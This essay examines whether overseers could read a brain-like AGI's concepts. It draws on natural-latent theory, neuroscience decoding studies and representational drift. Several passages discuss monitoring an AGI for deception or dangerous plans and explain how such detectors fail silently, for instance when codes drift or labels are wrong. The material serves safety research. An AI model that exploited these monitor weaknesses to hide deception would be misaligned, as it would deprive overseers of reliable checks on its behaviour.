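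This claim is empirical, so mathematics alone cannot establish it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites some evidence for it. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have ruled out most of the things a word could refer to. Artificial networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks seem to develop similar ones. Wentworth and Lorell then look for conditions that would guarantee a translation between two agents' concepts.

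They divide the observed world into parts and define a natural latent by two conditions:

- The parts are independent given the latent, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
- Each part alone is enough to determine the latent.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any chunk gives the temperature of the rest, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk reveals almost nothing more about the others.

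A looser version of the second condition requires only that any large enough subset of the parts determine the latent. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a biased die give nearly the same estimate of the bias, though a single roll reveals little about it. Wentworth and Lorell recover the stricter condition by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

Their translation theorem assumes that two agents, here a person and an AGI, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, and that each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between the parts. The person can then guarantee that their latent is a function of the AGI's, whatever latent the AGI uses, if and only if the person's latent is natural.

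The proof relies on the AGI's latent capturing everything the two parts have in common. If either part alone determines the person's latent, that latent is something the parts have in common, so the AGI's latent determines it too. Conversely, the AGI could use a complete copy of either part as its latent, so the person's latent is guaranteed to be computable from the AGI's only if it is computable from each part alone, which is the second condition. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

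The theorem also allows for approximation. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The second batch almost perfectly predicts which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

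### What the translation theorem leaves open

A natural latent does not always exist. Two sisters' heights are related because they share genes and upbringing, but one sister's height is not enough to work out those shared influences. The heights of hundreds of siblings might be enough, which is why Wentworth and Lorell group many observations into large parts.

The function that translates between latents could also be very complicated. An AGI that used a complete copy of a photograph as its latent would satisfy the theorem, since the colour of a bicycle in the photograph is a function of the pixels, but people would still have to find that function to read the colour. The theorem therefore guarantees that the information is present, which is also what a successful probe shows.

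The theorem also doesn't determine which axes the AGI uses. Suppose that tasting any slice of a cake reveals the sweetness and richness of the whole cake, and that the slices have nothing else in common. The pair (sweetness, richness) is then a natural latent over the slices. So is any other pair (u, v) that can be calculated from sweetness and richness and from which they can be calculated. Two agents could therefore be guaranteed to share all the information about the cake while one thought in terms of sweetness and richness and the other in terms of u and v.

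The assumption that the agents make the same predictions is reasonable for familiar things but less so for a machine that understands the world better than people do. The other assumption, that an agent's latents explain why two parts of the world are related, is easier to satisfy for a capable AGI than for people. The AGI's latents might well explain the relationship, in which case people's natural concepts would be functions of them. For the AGI's natural concepts to be functions of people's, people would also need an explanation, which they would lack where the AGI has discovered something new.

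### The pointers problem and "daytime"

The pointers problem, which Wentworth described in 2020, arises because people's values concern things in their own world models. Someone who wants a friend to be happy cares about the friend's happiness, which is a latent variable, and would not be satisfied by just seeing a smile. To act on that wish, an AI needs something in its own model that corresponds to the friend's happiness, and someone has to specify what counts as corresponding. Sometimes the AI's model contains nothing that corresponds, as in Byrnes's example of a person whose world model contains ghosts. An AGI that attributed the noises at night to the plumbing would represent the ghost the person wanted to appease only as something the person believed in.

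Natural latents offer a partial answer, since these concepts must have a counterpart under the theorem's conditions. Byrnes and Wentworth discussed online how many human concepts this might cover. Byrnes had described Wentworth's programme as an attempt to define the objects in a three-dimensional world and use those definitions to prove things about an AGI's motives. He was sceptical because many things people care about, such as honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell or daytime, are hard to describe as objects with a location.

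Wentworth replied that natural abstractions need not have a location. Light meters at many places in the same area give strongly correlated readings, so someone who measures bright light outside their house can be confident that it is also bright outside the office. People use the word "daytime" for the information these readings share.

This answer works well for daytime. Either meter alone is enough to tell whether it is day, except near dusk or dawn. An AGI might track the angle of the sun and have no separate entry for daytime, but any latent that explained why the meters agree would also determine whether it was day.

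Honesty is a harder case because a good liar tries to make their words, expression and records look as they would if the story were true. To the extent that they succeed, people can't detect the lie from any of these, and the theorem no longer guarantees a translation. The AGI may still have a concept of honesty that people could find, but there would have to be some other reason to think so.

Byrnes also considered matching an AGI's world model against a large, human-readable one written by people. He expected a fuzzy match, with each model missing some of what the other contained. He was slightly hopeful because software can learn to translate between languages without example translations, which suggests that similar internal structure can reveal shared meaning. This could fail in the way the rotation example shows, since we couldn't tell sweetness from icing by structure alone if the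 model is equally symmetrical in both.

The two also disagreed about concepts that people do not have yet. Wentworth expects an AGI to form some, but he thinks people will be able to understand them. For example, a person from a desert may have no concept of snow but would understand it after seeing some. He therefore thinks it should be fairly straightforward to model how people would reason about such concepts and value them.

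Byrnes replied with the example of an em, a person emulated on a computer. Someone who had never thought of ems and had to decide whether to care about their welfare would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice which thoughts provoked an innate caring reaction. Byrnes thinks an AI able to predict that person's decision would have to do much the same, and so would already contain something like an AGI with human social instincts. Wentworth expected, without much confidence, that the part of the mind that generates values could be separated from the rest of human reasoning. The desert example supports Wentworth's view about understanding a new concept, but it does not show that people's reactions to it would be easy to predict.

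### Identified, shared and understood

Whether experience determines an AGI's concepts, whether people share them, and whether people can understand them are separate questions. A machine with an infrared camera might have concepts that were completely determined by its data but matched nothing in human experience. An AGI can also share a human concept of something that doesn't exist. For example, it would learn what people mean by a ghost if it read enough novels.

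These theorems are furthest from showing that people could understand a learned concept. Temperature is a single number, but a natural latent could consist of ten thousand numbers that interact in complicated ways. Every AGI might learn such a latent, and researchers might locate and measure it precisely, without anyone being able to say what it meant. The salesperson's heuristics could be just as hard to explain, even though a person already uses them.

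A safety team looking for the concept "deceiving my supervisor" would mainly need the AGI to have it in a form that a probe could recover from labelled examples, even if the concept had no latent of its own. A proof of identifiability would be of little help to a team trying to understand an unfamiliar pattern.

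## What recording and decoding the cortex has and has not achieved

Neuroscientists have trained probes on labelled examples for decades, though they usually call them decoders. They work under much worse conditions than an AGI's developers would. They can reach only a small share of the neurons, they can't run a brain twice from the same state, and they can safely disturb very little of it. Some of their difficulties come from these conditions, but others would remain even if the brain were software.

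### Predicting the visual cortex

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire most when an edge in one small part of the visual field has a particular angle. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described such cells in cats around 1960. To find a cell's preferred angle, a researcher shows the animal edges at many angles and plots the cell's firing rate against the angle. This plot is called a tuning curve, and it peaks at the preferred angle.

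In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network to predict how individual neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to video. They trained its core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons across eight mice. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the smaller parts around it. They scored each neuron by the correlation between its predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation that noise would allow, so a perfect model would score 1. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the median neuron scored above 0.65. Networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of data to do as well.

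The model also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training, such as flashing dots and drifting noise. The team measured orientation tuning in three mice and then repeated the experiment on their models. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest tuning, the preferred angles measured in the mice and in the models differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser cutoff that included 43% of neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees.

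This is a success at predicting a system in new situations, although the mice only watched a screen and had no task. But the model is a deep network without labels, and it describes each neuron's preferences with 512 numbers. The team has in effect copied part of one opaque network into another. The copy is very useful because researchers can run unlimited experiments on it, even after the mouse is dead, but they still have to work out what it computes.

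### Concept cells

Orientation is a simple property of an image. The best evidence that single neurons can respond to something closer to a concept comes from people with epilepsy whose doctors implanted electrodes to find where their seizures start. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded eight such patients' neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

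In a first session, the team showed each patient about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. In a later session, they showed several views of whatever had set off a response. Of 993 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same thing. One unit fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

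In a third patient, one recorded unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and a Baha'i temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The unit's activity therefore matched what the patient thought the building was, which is what someone reading a world model would hope to find.

The patient's Jennifer Aniston cell probably represented other things too. If a person knew 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responded to exactly one of them, a session with 47 units, the average in the study, and 94 pictures would turn up 47 × 94 / 10,000 ≈ 0.44 responsive units. The team found about six per session. That number is inflated because later sessions favoured pictures that had already worked, but the team also concluded that each cell might well represent more than one thing. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston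 cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) explain such cases by association. They describe a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both fought Sylvester Stallone in the *Rocky* films, but not to Stallone. Other researchers have proposed that some of these cells respond to shared visual features instead. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the rival study showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, and the dispute is still open. Under either explanation, the label researchers give a cell depends heavily on which pictures they tried.

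These cells may also hold little of what a person knows. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe them as pointers to detailed representations spread across the neocortex. Someone who found the Aniston cell could tell when the patient was thinking of her, but would have to look elsewhere to learn what the patient believed about her.

### Decoding speech

Speech decoders come closest to turning thoughts into sentences. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported a system that produced text from what a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement, was trying to say. Another person with ALS has since used a speech decoder in everyday life. Both systems required their users to try to speak.

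Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether imagined speech would work as well. They recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people who had lost clear speech through ALS or a stroke. In one task, participants attempted, imagined, heard or read seven words, so a random guess would be right 14.3% of the time. For one participant, a decoder identified 97.9% of attempted words and 72.6% of words she imagined speaking. The same word produced a similar but weaker pattern when she imagined it than when she attempted it.

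To decode whole sentences, the team used up to an hour of imagined speech cued by text, and earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoders got 14%, 24% and 33% of words wrong for three participants. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, error rates for two of those participants ranged from 26% to 54%. Recordings from outside the head are much less informative. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas as a function of the subjective loudness of inner speech* reports that five imagined phrases could be distinguished better than chance from magnetic recordings.

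A decoder trained only on attempted speech also did better than chance on imagined speech, which is encouraging for Cannell's proposal to monitor an AGI's inner monologue. Overseers might be able to train a decoder on labeled examples of what an AGI says aloud, then use it on what the AGI says to itself.

However, the decoders did much worse when nobody had told the participants what to think. In one task, two participants counted shapes on a screen. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise during the count, so it had picked up some signal from the counting. With the large vocabulary, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 number words for one participant and 2.0 for the other. When the team asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, though it contained more words than when they tried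 to clear their minds.

The labels also determine what a decoder ignores. To protect users' privacy, Kunz and colleagues trained one decoder to treat imagined speech as silence. In tests on recorded data, it produced little output during imagined sentences and still decoded attempted ones. A badly labelled decoder could likewise ignore some of an AGI's activity without the overseer knowing.

Some of the thoughts that matter most would be hard to label correctly. When researchers ask a volunteer to imagine a sentence, they know roughly what the volunteer did. But if a safety team asks an AGI to imagine deceiving its supervisor, the resulting activity may differ from the activity during a real attempt.

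### Mixed selectivity and missing neurons

Many cortical neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning their activity depends on several variables at once. Suppose neuron A fires 10 times a second, plus 5 if there is cake and another 5 if the animal is hungry. Neuron B also fires 10 times a second, plus 5 if there is cake but minus 5 if the animal is hungry. If A fires 15 times a second, there could be cake alone or hunger alone. B fires 15 times a second in the first case and 5 in the second. A decoder that reads both neurons can therefore distinguish the two cases, which no one could do by studying A alone.

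The task can also change what makes a neuron fire. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations between concepts* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021), twelve patients compared pictures. Of 61 concept neurons, 33 also responded to pictures of other things when the patient had to compare them with the neuron's preferred concept. The neuron may still have stood for that concept, which the patient now had in mind, but anyone who labelled its activity by the picture on the screen would mislabel it. But *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that context made little difference, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

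Researchers can only work out such codes if they record enough of the neurons involved. In a typical concept-cell session, they recorded 47 units from a brain with about 86 billion neurons. In 2021, Jeffrey Demas and colleagues recorded about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, only about 1.4% of the roughly 70 million in its brain.

Researchers must also test the right concepts. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep reflects contents, not sequence of events*, 314 units responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to its written name. Any of the units that responded to none of the pictures might have responded if the researchers had shown the right thing.

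### What a successful decoder leaves open

Even a highly accurate decoder may reveal little about how the brain works. Activity in the retina contains enough information for a powerful decoder to tell whether someone is looking at a cake, but the decoder, not the retina, would be recognizing the cake. Researchers often use simple decoders to limit this problem, but even a simple decoder can find information that the brain doesn't use.

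In a possible case from the speech study, the decoder used activity in one participant's motor cortex to identify 92.1% of the words she heard, compared with 80.0% of those she attempted to say. The activity might help her understand speech, prepare her to reply, or be a side effect of hearing words she knows how to say, so the result does not show that she needs her motor cortex to understand speech. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether her understanding changed.

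Even if such an experiment showed that the brain used the information, it would not show how the brain computed it.

### The microprocessor experiment

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand, the MOS 6502 chip. Early home computers used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections of its 3,510 transistors well enough to run games on a simulated copy. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours. They could record every simulated transistor and disable any of them.

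Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as an adder. It keeps intermediate results in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead anyone towards this explanation.

The first analysis applied an algorithm designed to find types of neuron to the chip's wiring. It sorted the transistors in one region into several types. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected differences in how the transistors were connected.

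They then broke the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Breaking any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two, and 186 for only one. The transistors in this last group belong to simple circuits such as adders, which are not specific to any game, so a neuroscientist who called some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would be wrong.

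Jonas and Kording next plotted tuning curves for the transistors, counting each switch from off to on as a spike and comparing the spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five they show was directly involved in setting it, and their tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Measures of the transistors' group activity gave results much like those from brains. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but the transistors in a larger group were far from independent. Average activity in different regions had rhythms similar to brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation and were of little use for tracing the flow of information.

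The team also used Granger causality, a method that tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Finally, "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose was known. Two components matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Identifying the components required knowing those signals in advance. The method found real variables, but they revealed little about how the chip processes information.

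Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not be enough to understand a brain, and that neuroscientists should first test their methods on systems whose workings are already known. They thought that tasks isolating a single computation would help, and that better theories would too, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

Jonas and Kording accept the objection that a brain is not a microprocessor, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, has one kind of component and does not behave randomly. A better objection is that brains are more robust. Breaking a single transistor stopped every game in 44% of cases, whereas brains usually tolerate the loss of a neuron, so damage may be more informative in a brain.

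Jonas and Kording's experiments were also cruder than good neuroscience. They only started up three games, whereas Hubel and Wiesel controlled what their cats saw. They acknowledge that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running. An AGI's developers would have this kind of control over its inputs.

The study also mainly tests whether methods can reveal how a machine computes, rather than what it has learned. The rules and pictures of *Donkey Kong* are in the program that the chip reads from memory, and the same transistors can run any other program. In a brain-like AGI, learned knowledge would be in the connections. The study's warning about misleading tuning curves still applies to studying both computation and learned knowledge.

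Biologists outside neuroscience have taken the warning seriously. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell research, suggests that gene regulation research may similarly have plenty of data but few satisfying explanations of mechanism.

### A map of a cubic millimetre

Jonas and Kording started with a complete wiring diagram. For mammals, the largest map that also includes recorded activity comes from the MICrONS project. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded about 76,000 neurons over 14 scans while one mouse watched videos. They then removed roughly a cubic millimetre of its cortex, cut it into almost 28,000 slices and spent six months photographing them with electron microscopes. Software traced more than 200,000 cells and detected 524 million synapses, the connections between neurons.

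Recordings alone could not show which of these neurons connect to each other. For one neuron, the team found 1,412 output synapses, 365 of which lead to cells whose responses they had also recorded. With many such cases, researchers can test general wiring rules. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, a companion study, found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, a rule that holds across layers and visual areas.

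The map still contains many errors, especially in the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. People had checked the axons of only 1,433 of about 84,000 neurons. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time worker makes perhaps 500 a week. At that rate, correcting the remaining axons would take about 330 to 3,300 person-years, although better software should reduce this greatly.

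Even a perfect map would leave out where some axons go after they leave the block of tissue, and how each synapse and neuron responds to its inputs. Because it shows the tissue at a single moment, it would also leave out how the connections changed as the mouse learned.

Researchers also cannot directly apply one mouse's map to another. In flies, a cell type often consists of a few neurons that do the same job in every individual, but a single mammalian type includes huge numbers of cells that respond best to different stimuli. Bae and colleagues therefore had to record activity and map connections in the same animal. Two brain-like AGIs with identical code but different experience would present a similar problem.

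The developers of an AGI would have its complete wiring diagram from the start, including the strength of every connection and the rule each unit follows. This is more than MICrONS could provide even after all the corrections. Jonas and Kording had roughly the same information about their chip.

### What software would change

The table sorts the difficulties by whether they come from working with living tissue.

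| Difficulty in studying a brain | In a brain-like AGI |
|---|---|
| Researchers can record few of the neurons | Removed: developers can save every unit's activity |
| Recordings are noisy | Removed: the values are exact, and developers can store any random numbers the program uses |
| Researchers cannot repeat a run exactly | Removed for a saved copy, but the original keeps learning |
| Researchers can change very little | Removed: developers can alter any connection and restore it afterwards |
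| There are too many parts to examine one by one | Remains |
| Concepts are spread over many units | Remains |
| Learned patterns have no labels | Remains |
| Researchers lack an agreed standard of explanation | Remains |

Neuroscientists have put a great deal of effort into overcoming difficulties that an AGI's developers could avoid. Kunz and colleagues first tested attempted and imagined speech in separate blocks, but firing rates drift over time, so they couldn't tell whether a difference in average activity came from the task or the drift. They had to run another experiment with the two kinds of trial mixed together, which revealed a direction in the activity that separates trying to speak from imagining it. An AGI's developers could run the same saved copy twice, changing one thing between runs, and attribute any difference to that change.

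Complete recording would not solve the problem of scale, and would in one way make it worse, because developers would need a way to choose which data to examine. The simulation of a chip with a few thousand transistors produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and an AGI with billions of units would produce far more.

Developers could untangle mixed codes more easily if they had access to every unit, as in the example of neurons A and B. But they would first have to know to look for cake and hunger.

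Researchers also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Jonas and Kording mention two related standards, being able to repair a broken system and being able to replace a part with a synthetic substitute. They also discuss the levels proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: what problem the system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, argue that studying the brain at any one of these levels is unlikely to be enough for AI safety. A safety team could settle for less than a full explanation if it could predict and prevent dangerous behaviour, but it would then need a standard for how reliable those predictions had to be.

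### The example of artificial networks

Artificial neural networks are a test of how much these advantages help, because researchers have always had full access to the ones they train. In 2017, Jonas and Kording observed that this access had led to progress on networks that classify images, while more complex networks remained opaque. They suggested that the brain might also be hard to understand if it learns by anything like gradient descent.

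Methods have improved a lot since then, but researchers with full access to a network still don't fully understand it. For example, they haven't settled what sparse-autoencoder features mean. Software removes some of the difficulties of studying a brain, but scale, distributed codes and missing labels remain, and these are enough to prevent a complete account of today's networks. A brain-like AGI would have all three problems unless its design made its concepts easier to separate or name.

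Access to a network is still useful, because researchers can suppress a feature throughout the network and run it again, which nobody can do with a concept in a human cortex. Mineault and colleagues propose using methods from neuroscience to help interpret AI systems, and tools developed for those systems to help explain brains.

People can also make good use of a system they only partly understand. The speech decoders work although nobody can fully explain how the motor cortex produces words. A detector for an AGI's dangerous plans might work the same way, but its developers would need examples of such plans to train it and a way to check it on plans they had not thought of.

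## Representational drift and learning that never stops

Engineers who built a detector for an AGI's dangerous plans would want it to still work a month later. Decoders fitted to a brain often don't last that long. The set of neurons that responds to a thing can gradually change while the animal's behaviour towards it stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. A brain-like AGI would keep learning while in use, so its developers should expect something similar.

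### How much the code changes

Some of the first large recordings of drift came from the hippocampus, where a place cell fires when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. Ziv et al. (2013) fixed microscopes weighing less than two grams each to the skulls of four mice and followed 515 to 1,040 cells per mouse. The mice ran back and forth on a familiar 84 cm track in ten sessions over 45 days. About a fifth of the cells had a place field on any given day, but the membership of this group kept changing. Of the cells with a field in one session, about 25% also had a field five days later, and about 15% did thirty days later.

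The cells dropped in and out of the code, but a cell that had a place field in both sessions generally had it in the same spot. A decoder fitted thirty days earlier could therefore still locate the mouse from the cells that had returned, with a median error of no more than about 13 cm.

The changes go further in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into what it does. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual maze in which white walls meant a left turn and black walls a right turn, and they made almost no mistakes. After about 20 days, most neurons whose activity had tracked some aspect of the task had lost or changed that relationship. Only about 7% of neurons were consistent over the whole period. Few neurons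 switched their preference from one turn to the other, and many more gained or lost a preference.

The mice seem to have needed this area for the task. When the team silenced it in other mice, accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance.

In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) found even greater turnover in the piriform cortex, which many researchers had thought was where the brain identifies smells. They followed 379 units in six mice for 32 days, and only 2.8% of the units responded stably to the set of smells. A linear decoder trained on the first day performed close to chance by the last. When the team paired one smell with a foot shock in some mice, those mice kept fleeing from it, although the activity it evoked drifted about as fast as the activity for neutral smells.

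In the visual cortex, drift depends on what the animal is looking at. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, showed twelve mice the same moving stripes and the same 30-second film once a week for five to seven weeks. Of the neurons tuned to the angle of the stripes, 96% kept a preferred angle within one step of the original, out of twelve angles. Responses to the film drifted more, even in neurons that responded stably to the stripes, though the difference was small or absent in a few mice. Rubin and Ziv, in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, also report drift in recordings from six visual areas of mice that watched the same films repeatedly. Researchers who tested a decoder only with stripes would therefore overestimate how long it would stay accurate.

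### Stable areas and changes that only look like drift

Other parts of the brain change much less. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) reports that responses to smells stayed relatively stable over months in the olfactory bulb, which sends input to the piriform cortex. The drift in the piriform cortex therefore probably arises there or in the connections leading to it.

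The evidence on movement is mixed. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, a 2017 review, describes conflicting results from the motor cortex of monkeys and the strong effect of measurement noise on estimates of a neuron's preferred direction. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* (2017) reports that the relationship between movement and activity in the motor cortex and striatum was stable for at least 20 days. Shinotsuka, Tanaka and colleagues report stability in one type of neuron in mice in *Layer 5 Intratelencephalic Neurons in the Motor Cortex Stably Encode Skilled Movement* (2023).

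Driscoll and colleagues suggest that areas close to the senses or to movement need stable codes, while areas that form associations need flexible ones. The piriform cortex is an exception, because it is a primary sensory area but its code is not stable. If the suggestion is broadly right and applies to an AGI, it would make a safety team's work harder, because concepts such as deception would have flexible codes.

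Some apparent drift may come from changes in the animal's state. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, reanalysed recordings from mice that saw the same film in two blocks more than an hour apart. Activity changed most in the mice whose pupil size changed most, a sign that their arousal had changed, and was fairly stable in mice whose state stayed much the same. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* makes a related case about how an animal samples a stimulus. An unchanged code can look different if the mouse is more alert or looks at another part of the screen.

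Sadeh and Clopath studied changes over hours, so their result doesn't show that arousal explains changes over weeks. Schoonover and colleagues argue that arousal can't explain the changes they found, because those changes accumulated instead of varying around a fixed average. They also had to rule out that their electrodes had picked up different neurons. Responses to familiar smells drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones in the same neurons during the same sessions, which would be hard to explain if they had lost track of the neurons.

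An AGI's developers would not have the tracking problem, but they could still mistake a change of context for a change in the model's representations. To avoid this, they would need to compare saved copies of the model on the same input, starting from the same temporary state.

### Why codes drift

One possible cause of drift is random change among equally good solutions. Suppose an animal's behaviour depends only on the sum of two connection strengths, which has to be 10. Strengths of 10 and 0 work as well as 5 and 5. A random change that alters the sum causes an error, which learning corrects, but nothing corrects a change that strengthens one connection and weakens the other by the same amount. Over time, the two strengths can change a lot without affecting behaviour.

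This explanation predicts drift that has no preferred direction and continues when the animal is learning nothing new. In *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* (2024), mice either performed a familiar task every day for a week or took the week off. The small changes in their prefrontal cortex were the same in both cases, which suggests that the changes depended on elapsed time rather than practice. The random changes need not be in the connections between neurons. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) presents a model in which only neurons' excitability (how easily they fire) varies, and compares the resulting drift with recordings from several brain areas.

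Another possibility is that the brain keeps learning and partly overwrites its old patterns. If so, drift should depend on experience. In the piriform cortex of mice, responses to smells the mice met every day drifted by about 0.4 degrees a day (measured as the angle between patterns of activity), compared with 0.9 degrees for unfamiliar smells. When daily exposure stopped, responses to the familiar smells drifted as fast as the others, so repeated exposure seems to have slowed the drift.

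Driscoll and colleagues tested the effect of new learning by teaching two mice additional wall patterns. Neurons changed more within a session while the mice were learning, but the rate of change from day to day stayed about the same. Neurons that had recently responded to the old patterns were also more likely to respond to the new ones. These results suggest that the new learning became part of a process of change that was already under way.

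Drift may also come from regularisation, a pressure towards simpler or more economical solutions. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Aviv Ratzon and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial network on a simple navigation task and kept training it after it had mastered the task. Its performance stayed high while its activity slowly became sparser, with fewer units active. If regularisation causes drift in the brain, the code should also move towards sparser activity, and its movement in that direction should eventually slow or stop. The hippocampus partly fits this prediction, since *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) cites evidence that its activity becomes sparser over hours. But sparseness in the piriform cortex barely changed over 32 days, so this kind of regularisation can't explain much of the drift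 there.

These explanations are compatible, and different areas may drift for different reasons. Drift may also have a function. *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, a 2024 review, includes the idea that drift gives memories a time stamp, so an animal can distinguish today's visit to a place from last week's. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, greatly reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting cells in another part that sends signals to it. They also found that drift was concentrated around transitions between episodes, which steady noise would not produce.

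In a brain-like AGI, what developers could do about drift would depend on its cause. Connections in software do not change on their own, so developers could avoid random drift by not programming it in. Drift that came from learning would be much harder to remove without removing some of the learning.

### What happens to a fixed readout

Suppose engineers build a cake detector from a weighted sum of an AGI's activity. On the day they fit it, the weights line up exactly with the cake pattern, so cake gives a reading of 1. Each day after that, the pattern keeps 90% of the previous day's overlap with the weights, and the rest moves into directions the detector does not measure.

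After 1 day: 0.9

After 2 days: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

After 10 days: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

On the tenth day, the AGI represents cake as strongly as before, but the detector picks up only about 35% of the pattern. If the detector reports cake whenever the reading exceeds 0.5, and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.25, it catches 98% of cakes on the first day and 27% on the tenth. Engineers could lower the threshold to 0.17, about halfway between zero and the new average reading. This would raise detections to 76%, but false alarms would rise from 2% to 24%.

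The detector would fail without any obvious sign. A deception detector, for example, would report deception less often, and the engineers might conclude that the AGI had become more honest.

A loss of 10% a day is faster than the loss in the olfactory recordings. Schoonover and colleagues compared the sizes of the units' responses on different days and found an R² of 0.94 within a day, 0.52 after eight days and 0.08 after 32. If we treat the square roots of these figures as overlaps, the code lost between 3% and 4% a day, and a fixed readout would lose half its signal in about 20 days.

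A detector can tolerate some loss if it reads enough neurons. In the parietal recordings, decoders trained on one day and tested on another did better when they used more cells, and they distinguished the two trial types at above-chance accuracy for days or weeks. But a decoder can be imprecise and still choose correctly between two well-separated options, and Driscoll and colleagues think higher accuracy would probably need a readout that changes with the code.

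### Realigning a readout

If every pattern has moved in the same way, engineers can correct all their readouts with only a few known examples. Consider a system with two neurons, whose activity is measured relative to a baseline so that it can be negative. At first the patterns are:

- cake: (1, 0)
- rain: (0, 1)
- debt: (0.6, 0.8)

A debt detector with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gives debt a reading of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The whole code then rotates by 90 degrees, which puts cake at (0, 1), rain at (−1, 0) and debt at (−0.8, 0.6). With the same weights, the detector now gives debt a reading of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 and cake a reading of 0.8, so it detects cake instead of debt.

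Engineers can repair the detector without new examples of debt. They show the system cake and rain, which serve as anchors, and see that both patterns have turned by 90 degrees. When they turn the detector's weights by the same amount, to −0.8 and 0.6, the detector reads 1 for debt again. This works because a rotation moves every pattern but preserves the distances and angles between them.

Real measurements are noisy, so engineers would look for the rotation that brings the old anchor patterns closest to the new ones overall. A space with more dimensions would require more anchors, but the number would still be feasible. If an AGI stored each concept as 500 numbers, about 500 sufficiently different anchors would determine the rotation, and engineers could use it to update the readouts for all ten million concepts.

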